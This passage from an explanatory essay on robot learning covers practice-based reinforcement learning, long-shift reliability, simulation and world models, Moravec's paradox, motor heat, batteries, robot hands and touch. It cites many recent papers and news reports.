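Practice also helps with precision. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, left a large robot model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the robot's movements during the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of a task. The training needed between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. On a task that involved driving a small screw, the success rate rose from 20 to 65 percent.

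Half of the robot's attempts with Ethernet plugs were faster than every human demonstration. It had learned to press and wiggle the connector, which none of the operators had done. The robot succeeded less often on whole tasks than on the hard phase alone, because it sometimes failed earlier, while grasping or lifting. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) reports that the same method succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts on another screw task.

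Su and colleagues let their robots practice only the steps that kept failing. Half an hour of practice at inserting a cable raised success on the whole task from 50 to 95 percent, though they tested each version only 20 times. Judging by the paper's averages, success on the harder earbud task rose from about 10 to 40 percent. Another method, given the same robot time to practice the whole task, got worse and sometimes failed to unplug a cable it had previously unplugged reliably.

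Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs that determined when the robot practiced and whether an attempt had succeeded, so progress in language models is already reducing the work people have to do. People still had to step in when an earbud fell on the floor or got stuck in its case and the robot could not pull it out.

High reliability on one task in one setting now seems to take hours of practice. At Lei and colleagues' average of 14 hours, a thousand tasks would take 14,000 hours, which is small compared with the datasets used for pretraining. The harder problem is that skills carry over unevenly. Their pouring robot succeeded 90 percent of the time when water replaced the nuts it had practiced with, but only 60 percent of the time with a new container, even after extra training.

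### Running for a whole shift

In most tests, someone resets the scene after a failure, but a robot at work has to continue from whatever state the failure left. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that robot foundation models often get into states they cannot recover from during long runs. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), errors often appear a few hours into a shift, and a person has to fix them. Both articles rely on Dyna Robotics, which sells a product meant to avoid these failures.

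*A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes Dyna's 24-hour run, in which robot arms had to take each napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin. The arms folded 0.6 percent of the napkins badly, which did little harm, but getting stuck would have ended the run. To have an even chance of folding 850 napkins without getting stuck, a robot can get stuck only about once in 1,200 napkins, one-seventh as often as these arms folded one badly. One run isn't enough to determine that rate, but it suggests that recovery mattered more than perfect folding. Dyna mentions one case of recovery, in which the robot picks up several napkins and has to separate them.

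Work for paying customers is better evidence. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99 percent passed the quality check. heise online reports that the robots run up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries. However, the towels are uniform and folded on a table, and a person can refold the 1 percent that fail.

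Humanoids have managed long runs too. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* describes a livestream in which Figure's robots sorted about 50,000 packages in nearly 40 hours, with no reported failures. The article gives no count of misplaced packages, so this probably means that no robot broke down or needed rescuing. Humanoid.guide reports that Sunday Robotics reached 99 percent on one type of chore in homes with a wheeled robot, but the company chose the homes and the chore and measured the result itself.

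Humanoids are also starting to do some precise factory work. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses them to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes the job much harder than inserting a rigid plug.

### Checking, retrying and undoing

If a language model fails at a task one time in three, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 96 percent of the time. A programmer can run all three at once, keep a version that passes the tests and delete the rest. This works only if there is a way to recognize the right answer and the failures have different causes, but both are often true in programming.

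Retrying helps robots as well. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time finishes the 100-step job 37 percent of the time. If it notices nine out of ten of its errors and can repeat those steps, it finishes about 90 percent of the time, almost the same as if its error rate per step were cut tenfold. Learning to notice and repair mistakes can therefore substitute for a good deal of precision. This calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first, which may not be true if bad lighting or an awkward grip caused the error.

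How often a robot can retry depends on the job. It can try again when a package slips back onto the belt, a towel crumples or a toy misses its box, because the object is in much the same state as before. Amazon's Vulcan also calls a person when it cannot handle an item. Plugging in a cable allows several tries if the robot pushes gently, but too much force may bend the pins. Pouring, cutting, drilling and carrying glasses mostly allow one try.

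For jobs like these, the robot would have to catch the mistake before making it, as the supervising language models in Anthropic's tests are beginning to do.

Driving is the longest-running example of physical work with little room for retries. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

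## Why robots run and dance before they can handle objects

On August 25, 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing (Associated Press, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, ABC News, 2026). The previous robot record, set three days earlier, was 9.39 seconds, and Usain Bolt's human record, set in 2009, is 9.58. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI (2026), so the best robot's average speed rose from less than 5 meters a second to 11.3 in one year.

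Robots appeared to have made much less progress with objects. A week after the race, the newsletter Understanding AI knew of nobody who had solved any of the chores that Benjie Holson had published in January, such as making a bed or hammering a nail. Karol Hausman, co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that people, himself included, are poor judges of what is impressive in robotics. Robots can do acrobatics that very few humans can, but he considers picking up a Coke can very difficult for them.

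The record-breaking robot fell after hitting the padded barrier at the finish. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the run was a significant milestone because balance, impacts and motors become harder to manage at higher speeds. He thought the fall raised more important questions, including whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles and keep working after a mistake.

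### How a robot learns to walk

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, describes one of the fastest published methods for teaching a robot to walk. Through reinforcement learning in simulation, two types of humanoid learned to walk over rough ground and keep their balance when pushed. Each type needed 15 minutes of training on a single graphics card.

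The training takes place in a physics simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. A small neural network controls all of them. Many times a second, it receives the joint angles, the body's rotation and a commanded speed, and outputs a target angle for every joint. At first the movements are random and the copies fall over.

After every movement, the simulator calculates a reward. Seo and colleagues give points for matching the commanded speed and direction, lifting the feet properly and not having fallen. They deduct points for leaning, crossing the feet and jerky movements. An attempt ends when anything other than a foot touches the ground. Training then adjusts the network to increase the average, over many attempts, of

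J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds ahead counts 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The robot therefore needs to learn the effects of a movement over only the next few seconds, and it gets feedback at every step.

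A network trained in just one simulated world would adapt to that world's quirks and might fall on a real floor. Developers therefore vary the simulated physics at random, a method called domain randomization. In *PRIOR* (2026), Seo and colleagues train a humanoid with 23 joints while varying the floor's friction coefficient between 0.2 and 1.5, making the body up to 5 kilograms heavier or lighter, and shifting its center of mass by up to 15 centimeters. They also delay the robot's commands and push it every few seconds. If the variation is wide enough, real conditions are within the range the network has trained on, and engineers can copy it onto the robot without further training.

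People still have to design the reward, and a standard one can fail at high speed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, taught a 1.8-meter humanoid to sprint. Above about 4 meters a second, every stride twists the torso, so a reward for turning at the right rate penalized the robot for running normally. At high speed they replaced it with

r = e^(−d/σ²) − βd

where d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the robot's direction of travel and its target direction, and σ and β are constants (0.7 and 0.1). This reward is 1 when the robot runs in the right direction and about 0.82 when it is 25 degrees off. In simulation, the robot's turning radius fell from 147 meters to 24, and it learned to lean into the bend although nothing rewarded leaning. After 15 hours of training on eight graphics cards, a lighter version of the robot ran 100 meters on a real track in 14 seconds.

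### How compute becomes skill

This kind of training uses compute to produce its data. The simulator generates the robot's experience and scores it automatically, so nobody has to record a demonstration, reset a scene or judge a result. Language models have a similar advantage in programming and mathematics.

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested how far motion tracking scales. In this task, a simulated humanoid is rewarded for copying recordings of human movement frame by frame. The same reward works for walking, crawling and dancing, so they did not need a new one for each skill. They used 700 hours of recordings and about 21,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). Enlarging the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters cut failures from 2.0 to 0.4 percent on kinds of movement that were not in the training data. Adding data and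 compute also helped. A real robot then completed 123 of 124 movements, compared with all 124 in simulation.

Compute seems to matter more than data for motion tracking. In *QTOP*, Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman (2026) varied the two separately and fitted a scaling law. With budgets of up to about 700 GPU-hours, more compute clearly reduced the error, while more recordings made little difference. For handling objects, however, Xiaomi found that data was the main limit.

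Better methods have reduced the computation needed even faster. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley, trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and used it to calculate directly how a change in the robot's movements would change the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate this from many noisy attempts. After three hours of training on one chip, the SuperMimic controller failed on 25 of 129,514 simulated movements, compared with 179 for SONIC, which had trained on 128 chips for a week. SuperMimic used about 7,000 times fewer GPU-hours and came less than a year after SONIC. It had a faster chip and less than half as much data, but these differences could explain only about a 13-fold saving.

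Of all robot skills, running and dancing have improved most like language models, since skill rises predictably with compute and better algorithms get more from each chip. But this progress will probably level off soon. SONIC and SuperMimic already succeed on nearly every test movement, and at top speed the hip and knee motors of Huang and colleagues' sprinter were at about 99 percent of their torque limits. When the team relaxed those limits in simulation, the robot ran faster. For the record speed to double again by next year, a robot would have to run 100 meters in 4.4 seconds, and robots already overheat and fall at current speeds.

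### Why contact with objects breaks the recipe

Dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything," as Brian Machado, who runs the startup Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. In February 2026, robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins and backflips on television. They had practiced a preset routine on a hard, flat stage that did not move.

A robot that learns by trial and error must sometimes succeed, because it learns from rewards. A walking robot can be rewarded for every moment it stays upright, but a robot that moves at random may make millions of attempts without ever hammering a nail. In 2017, researchers tried to teach hammering this way in simulation and failed when they rewarded only the finished job. When they also rewarded intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer, the robot succeeded after 50 hours of training, though its technique was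 awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours.

The simulator also has to get the physics right, and friction is much less forgiving for hands than for feet. Suppose a robot lifts a full soda can between two fingers. Each finger must press with a force of at least

F = mg / (2μ)

where m is the can's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. For a can of 0.35 kilograms, the force is 1.1 newtons if μ is 1.5 and 8.6 newtons if μ is 0.2, the two ends of the range in *PRIOR*. A walking robot can learn a single cautious gait that works across the whole range. No single grip works equally well, because one strong enough for a slippery can may crush a paper cup. The robot would have to feel the object slipping, and many robot hands have no sense of touch.

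This gets harder as the number of contact points grows. Each point can stick, slide or separate, so if each foot counts as one point, a walking robot has at most nine combinations of these states, while a hand touching an object at ten points has up to 59,049. Soft objects are harder still. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a towel can fold anywhere, so a simulator has to track thousands of points on it. Pillows, bags of chips and glasses of water all respond differently when a robot picks them up.

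Engineers call the resulting loss of performance on a real robot the sim-to-real gap. Even SONIC has this gap where the robot touches something. Its average upper-body position error was almost the same in reality as in simulation, at 22.2 and 21.8 millimeters, but its average foot error rose from 29.0 millimeters in simulation to 53.7 in reality.

Vision adds another gap between simulation and reality. Huang and colleagues' sprinter uses only joint and motion sensors, which are easy to simulate, but a robot usually needs cameras to handle objects, and simulated images don't look quite real. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* by using simulation to teach the model how the robot moves and recordings of people to teach it what real scenes look like. With 80 real demonstrations per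 task as well, the robot succeeded in 62.5 percent of attempts in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 8.8 percent when the model learned from the real demonstrations alone.

The walking recipe does work for some simple objects. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) describes a humanoid with flat rubber pads for hands that learned to pick up and carry objects in about 140 GPU-hours. That is about 560 times the 15 minutes that Seo and colleagues used on the same type of graphics card, even though the task doesn't require fingers. The algorithms differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

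### MolmoBot

*MolmoB0T* (March 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an ambitious attempt to teach robots manipulation in simulation alone. The team replaced trial and error with 1.7 million simulated demonstrations. Scripts with access to every object's exact position planned the movements, so no human operator had to demonstrate them. When a script missed a grasp, it tried again, and the team gave these retries extra weight in training so that the robot would learn to recover.

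The team randomized the lighting, surface textures, friction, camera positions and starting poses, and used indoor scenes from a library of more than 200,000. The data totaled 5,704 hours, according to Understanding AI. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, described the approach as a bet that enough variety in simulation could overcome the sim-to-real gap.

Training on simulated data alone worked for one kind of task, picking up objects and putting them where instructed. MolmoBot, trained this way, succeeded in 79.2 percent of 120 attempts in four real settings. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real recordings, succeeded in 39.2 percent. To check whether the data or the design made the difference, the team trained a copy of an older Physical Intelligence model, π0, only on the same simulated data. It succeeded in 46.5 percent of attempts,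 well above the original π0.

The task favored MolmoBot, whose training covered picking and placing, while π0.5 is a broader model. Opening a door went much worse. A version of MolmoBot specialized for doors succeeded 77.7 percent of the time in simulation, but on a real robot it grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two. Hardware faults spoiled some of these attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

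MolmoBot's results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found that adding new places helped far more than adding demonstrations. In MolmoBot's tests, extra demonstrations helped, while more simulated environments made little difference. The model may have needed less help with unfamiliar rooms because the task was only picking things up, each environment already had several rooms, and the vision network had already been trained on ordinary images.

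The team left out cloth, rope, food and tight insertions because simulators do not reproduce them well enough. AI systems that write better simulators might eventually change this, but most experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than Krishna.

### Learned world models as simulators

World models predict the result of a movement without anybody having to write the physics by hand. A model trained on video can learn how a drawer slides or an eggplant rolls without being told its friction. Meta's researchers used world models to choose a robot's movements, but *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can also generate practice and tests for a robot.

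In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot can practice inside such a model. They started with a robot model trained on real demonstrations. It attempted tasks in generated video, a vision-language model judged each result, and reinforcement learning strengthened what worked. They compared this with practice in an ordinary simulator by testing both on a real arm, with about 50 attempts per task.

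| Task | Demonstrations only | Practice in an ordinary simulator | Practice in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The world model did better on three of the four tasks, even though only the simulator had included digital copies of these exact tasks. These are still basic tasks on a small arm, and no success rate reaches 80 percent.

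World models may be more useful for testing robots than for training them. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight robot models through 4,186 generated 30-second attempts, using 100 GPU-hours. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.989 (1 is perfect) with those on the real-robot leaderboard RoboArena. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six robot models.

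World models are much less accurate about individual attempts. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best of those tested predicted correctly whether an attempt would succeed only 74 percent of the time. Both results can hold at once. If every verdict is right with probability 0.74, a robot model with a true success rate S will appear to have a rate of

0.74 · S + 0.26 · (1 − S) = 0.26 + 0.48 · S

The apparent success rate rises linearly with the true one, so the ranking is correct even though a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. But the apparent rates are inaccurate, and a robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time would appear to succeed 64 percent of the time.

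This works only if the errors affect all robot models equally. Objects sometimes vanish in RoboWorld's videos, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a robot model that exploits the simulator's flaws. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that a video model misranked robot models in tests across varied real scenes. Ordinary simulators can also mislead. Nearly all the robot models scored between 90 and 95 percent on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, but their real performance ranged from poor to good.

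Practicing in a world model is riskier than testing in one, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including movements that work only because of the model's mistakes. World models also need recordings from real robots to learn what a movement does. RoboWorld used recordings from the 350-hour DROID collection, but it was built on a model that could already generate general video. World models may therefore get more use out of scarce robot data, but they still need it.

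### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of unevenness in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Evolution has refined animals' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, and people use these abilities without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because evolution has had little time to improve it.

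Moravec's claim no longer holds for mobility, since robots now outrun every human, and robot perception has improved enormously. Robots still struggle to use their hands, which Moravec didn't mention in his original claim. Physical Intelligence's robots failed in almost half their attempts at chores that an eight-year-old would mostly find trivial, and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on nearly all of them. Language models, meanwhile, complete software tasks that take professionals many hours.

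Evolution also doesn't explain why robots could run before they could handle objects. Animals ran long before any of them had hands that could use tools, so on Moravec's account running should have been the harder skill for robots. A defender of that account could point to the amount of brain a skill uses instead of its age, since the human cortex devotes an unusually large area to the hands.

A simpler explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can easily generate practice and check the result. This is true of checkers, programming and running, but not of peeling an orange. If that is the main reason, the paradox should weaken as simulators, world models and recordings improve. Laundry supports this view. Cloth is very hard to simulate, yet robots fold towels fairly reliably because people recorded enough demonstrations for them to imitate.

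## The body: heat, energy, hands and touch

A robot that had learned every chore would still have to stop when its motors overheated or its battery ran out. Better software can make the robot use energy more slowly, but it can't increase how much a kilogram of battery holds. A humanoid's parts improve at very different speeds. Batteries improve by a few percent a year, while some robots that overheated badly have improved severalfold in a year or two.

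### Motors and heat

Torque is turning force. When a robot bends its knees, its weight tends to fold them further, and the knee motors have to resist. The torque they need is the weight they support multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. A motor's torque is proportional to its electric current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so

P = R · τ² / (G · k)²

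where P is the heat produced each second, τ is the torque at the joint, R is the electrical resistance of the windings, G is the gear ratio and k is the torque the motor produces per unit of current. Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heat.

Crouching therefore heats a robot's knee motors far more than standing does. Unitree's G1, a small humanoid that many laboratories use, weighs 35 kilograms. Suppose 28 of those are above the knees, so that each knee supports 14. If the robot stands almost straight, with the weight 2 centimeters horizontally from the joint, each knee needs a torque of about 2.7 newton-meters. In a crouch that puts the weight 15 centimeters away, each knee needs about 21, which produces 56 times as much heat. Adding a 5-kilogram box at the same horizontal distance from the knees raises the heat by another 39 percent.

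A robot's motors can overheat even when it isn't moving. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put a heavy load on a small four-legged robot so that its knees could not turn. One knee motor reached its limit of 72 °C and shut down after about 30 minutes.

*TWIST* (Ze, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes a G1 copy a person's whole-body movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous work, especially when it crouched, and had to cool between tests.

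The G1 has improved since then. Understanding AI quotes estimates from Reyk Knuhtsen, who leads robotics research at SemiAnalysis. A year or two ago, a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about 5 minutes and then had to rest for 30 to 60, a duty cycle (the share of time a machine can work) of 8 to 14 percent. By July 2026, it could work for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 of rest, or 33 to 60 percent. These are one analyst's rough figures, and the G1 may be worse than other humanoids because Unitree builds it to be cheap.

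Overheating is an old problem. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a robot whose team skipped the stairs in its first run at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a 2015 contest for disaster-response robots. Any delay while the robot stood on one leg would have made it overheat and fall. Larger motors would run cooler, but they are heavy, and *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning* (2024) notes the difficulty of fitting powerful enough motors into a life-sized humanoid while keeping its proportions and weight human.

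### Moving in ways that produce less heat

A motor under a steady load warms until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. If the load would eventually take the motor 90 degrees above room temperature, but it shuts down at 60 degrees above, it will stop before the temperature levels off. If the robot moves so that the motor has to produce a fifth less torque, the heat falls by 36 percent and the motor levels off at about 58 degrees above room temperature, so it can run until the battery is empty. A modest change in movement can therefore greatly extend working time.

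Several teams have used reinforcement learning to find such movements for four-legged robots.

| Robot | Ordinary controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1 with a 3 kg load | Overheated after about 7 minutes | Ran for over 27 minutes |
| Unitree Go2-W, which has wheels on its legs | Overheated after 34 minutes | Ran for 51 minutes, leveling off near 60 °C |
| Unitree Go2 with a 5 kg load | Overheated after 19 minutes | Ran for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty |

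*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), the source of the last result, solves a problem with the training method. Motors take many minutes to heat up, but reinforcement learning mostly connects a movement with rewards in the next few seconds. The team therefore used each motor's squared torque and speed over a single stride to calculate the temperature at which it would eventually settle, and rewarded the robot for lowering the highest of these temperatures. The robot walked 10 kilometers instead of 1.1, without sensing its own temperature. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, instead gave the A1's controller its motor temperatures.

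The Go2-W's gain came from spreading the load across its motors. Its original controller let the legs drift outward and strain the hip motors, which cool poorly because they sit inside the body. The new controller regularly lifts the feet to bring the legs back in. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average squared torque, summed over the joints, rose by about 15 percent, but the hottest motor stayed much cooler. The new gait worked only on flat ground, so the team had to switch to another controller for stairs.

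A humanoid has only two legs to share the load, and may gain less. The best evidence comes from *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026), which describes a G1 entered in the World Humanoid Robot Games. At first, the robot's overheating protection stopped its motors after about 50 meters of running, and it fell. The team penalized hip torque in training, attached metal plates to carry heat away and limited the robot's speed as it warmed up. It then finished 1,500 meters in 7 minutes 44 seconds. The team made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

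Heat still limited the robot's pace. In the 1,500 meters, its hottest motor electronics took almost eight minutes to reach 119 °C. In the 100 meters, where the robot ran about 40 percent faster with a different controller, they reached 120 °C in 22 seconds.

### Magnets, gears and screws

A motor turns because its current pushes against permanent magnets. The strongest magnets on the market are alloys of the rare-earth metal neodymium with iron and boron, and the best already store more than 80 percent of the magnetic energy theoretically possible for the alloy. Unless a new material is found, better magnets can improve motors only slightly.

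When a motor is 100 degrees above room temperature, its magnets lose about 11 percent of their strength and the resistance of its copper windings rises by about 39 percent. The motor then produces about 75 percent more heat for the same torque. Inami and colleagues included a loss of torque in their simulated motors so that their robot would learn to cope with it. Manufacturers can add other rare-earth metals, such as dysprosium, to help magnets withstand heat, but this makes the magnets somewhat weaker.

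Gears can also reduce heat. By the formula above, doubling the gear ratio cuts the heat at a given torque to a quarter. It also halves the joint's top speed and quadruples the motor's inertia at the joint, so the limb hits harder when it bumps into something. Agility Robotics designed its own cycloidal actuators for the new legs of its Digit humanoid, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). In a cycloidal gear, a disc rolls around the inside of a ring of pins and spreads the load over many of them.

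Play in the gears also reduces precision. If a shoulder gear has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimeters away can move by 1.2 millimeters, and the elbow and wrist add their own errors. A robot can correct for some of this by watching its hand through a wrist camera. Some humanoids also use roller screws, which convert a motor's rotation into a straight push, and manufacturers have to grind their threads to within a few thousandths of a millimeter. Gears and roller screws are mature technologies, so the next gains are more likely to be in cost than in performance.

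### Batteries

A battery's run time is

t = m · e / P

where m is the battery's mass, e is the energy it stores per kilogram and P is the power the robot draws. A 10-kilogram battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram holds 2,000 watt-hours. If the robot draws 500 watts, it runs for four hours.

Adding batteries helps less and less because the robot has to carry them. Suppose this robot weighs 60 kilograms and the power it needs is proportional to its weight. A second 10-kilogram battery doubles the energy but raises the power to 583 watts, so the robot runs for 6.9 hours instead of eight. Even a robot made almost entirely of battery would run for only 24 hours.

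Better cells avoid this penalty, but cells improve slowly. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, which Sony sold in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram. Good cells now store 250 to 300, a gain of about 3.5 percent a year, or a doubling every 20 years. A few expensive cells for drones and aircraft store around 450, which would bring the rate to about 5 percent.

| | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
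|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram of battery | 3.5 percent | 19 percent |
| Training compute of the largest AI models, 2020 to 2025 | 4.2-fold | About 1,300-fold |

At this rate, the four-hour robot would run for about 4 hours and 45 minutes five years from now.

Charging has improved much faster. Agility unveiled its fifth-generation Digit in September 2026, and it should run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026) puts the previous generation at two minutes of work per minute of charging. With no other interruptions, the old ratio would allow 16 hours of work a day and the new one almost 22. Agility's own target is more than 20, according to Ticong's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (2026). The new robot's numbers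 are design figures, since customers will not start trials until the first half of 2027.

The charger has to supply energy ten times as fast as the robot uses it. Current heats a battery just as it heats a motor, so the cells need very low resistance. Agility's supplier, Nyobolt, achieves this with a new cell design and electrodes of carbon and metal oxide. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge spin-out Nyobolt demonstrates ultra-fast charging in ultra-fast sportscars* describes a prototype car that charged from 10 to 80 percent in under five minutes.

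A robot on this schedule would charge about 14 times a day, or 5,000 times a year. Many lithium-ion cells lose a fifth of their capacity within 500 to 2,000 full charges. The university reports that Nyobolt's cells avoid the usual degradation, but IT之家 notes that neither company has published how many charges Digit's battery will last or how much energy it holds.

### Hands

A simple gripper has two fingers that open and close together, which takes one motor. A human hand has more than 20 independent movements, which engineers call degrees of freedom. A robot hand that copies them all needs a separate motor for most of them, either in the hand or in the forearm, where it pulls on the finger through a cable.

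Small motors are weak because torque grows roughly with a motor's volume. A motor half as long and half as wide produces about an eighth as much torque. Designers can make up for this with higher gear ratios, but these add friction, which makes it harder for the robot to infer from the motor's current how hard a finger is pressing.

Hands also wear out quickly. A robot that grasps something every five seconds for 20 hours a day closes its hand 14,400 times a day, or about 5.3 million times a year. Each closing stretches the cables and grinds the gears a little. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the early 1990s, wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. The two-fingered gripper of the mid-1960s is still the most common robot hand, and the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties of it.

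Agility's solution is to make Digit's hands interchangeable. Customers can fit a paddle, a pincer, a claw or a five-fingered hand, depending on the job.

### Whether a robot needs touch

Brooks made that remark while arguing that better hands would not be enough either. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued that humanoids could not learn to use their hands well from video alone. Figure and Tesla were both planning to train their robots largely on recordings of people doing chores.

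He starts with the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers first converted the raw signal into a suitable form, often with methods that people had developed to record speech, pictures or writing for others to hear, see or read later. No comparable technology exists for recording what a hand feels and playing it back to somebody else.

He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations an object makes as it begins to slip. In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the matches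 and feel with the rest of her hand.

Brooks concludes that video of hands is the wrong data because it leaves out forces. Robots learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors detect at that moment, and he suspects this is the wrong thing to learn, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

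Robots soon did better than this suggests. Brooks had pointed to the chores in Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics as an example of what human hands do easily. Three months later, robots from Physical Intelligence had done most of them with simple grippers. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist AI showed two robot arms taking a phone out of its box and putting it back. Several roboticists told Understanding AI it was the most impressive demonstration they saw there. Generalist AI said it had only a few days to prepare and did not train the robot in the exhibition hall.

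Cameras can replace some of the missing information. A wrist camera shows a cloth bunching up or a plug sitting crooked, and a simple gripper needs less feedback than a five-fingered hand. The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had relied on touch in her fingertips all her life, had no chance to practice without it, and still lit the match.

But these robots have not quite refuted Brooks, because he was writing about learning from video, and the robots that did Holson's chores had learned mostly from people controlling robots. Nvidia's EgoScale experiments were a closer test because they used pretraining on human video, but the robot still needed some further training on robot recordings.

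The chores also took place in full view of the cameras. A reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that someone without touch could not pick the right object out of a bag without looking.

Working without touch most likely makes robots slower and less reliable. Physical Intelligence's robots were much slower than people at the chores, and numb fingertips also slowed the woman with the matches. This evidence is only suggestive, because other factors also slowed the robots. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the more reliable robots in commercial use, does have force sensors.

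Researchers are developing better ways to record touch. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT fixed a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimeters from the wearer's hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel resistance when the robot's fingers press on something. Sensors in the robot hand record the contact.

Brooks keeps a public list of dated predictions on his blog. The 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, still includes his 2018 forecast that dexterous robot hands will become generally available no earlier than 2030. He adds that he hopes they will be available by 2040.

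### Legs and falling

A standing robot is like a broom balanced on its handle. If it leans slightly and nothing corrects it, the lean grows according to

x(t) = x₀ · cosh(t · √(g/h))

where x₀ is the starting lean, h is the height of the robot's center of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. With the center of mass at 90 centimeters, a 1-centimeter lean becomes 30 centimeters in about 1.2 seconds. The robot's controller therefore has to keep moving its feet and joints to stay upright. When the motors lose power, the robot falls.

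Motors can lose power for reasons that nobody foresaw. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that several Digit robots developed a fault after they had been in use for a while. When one of them crouched, a leg failed and the robot fell over, but it worked normally when it stood up again. This happened because a circuit board in the leg had gradually flexed until crouching disconnected a cable.

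The energy of a fall is

E = m · g · h

where m is the robot's mass and h is how far its center of mass drops. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass grows eightfold and it also falls twice as far, so the energy grows 16-fold. Brooks gives a factor of eight, which counts only the extra mass.

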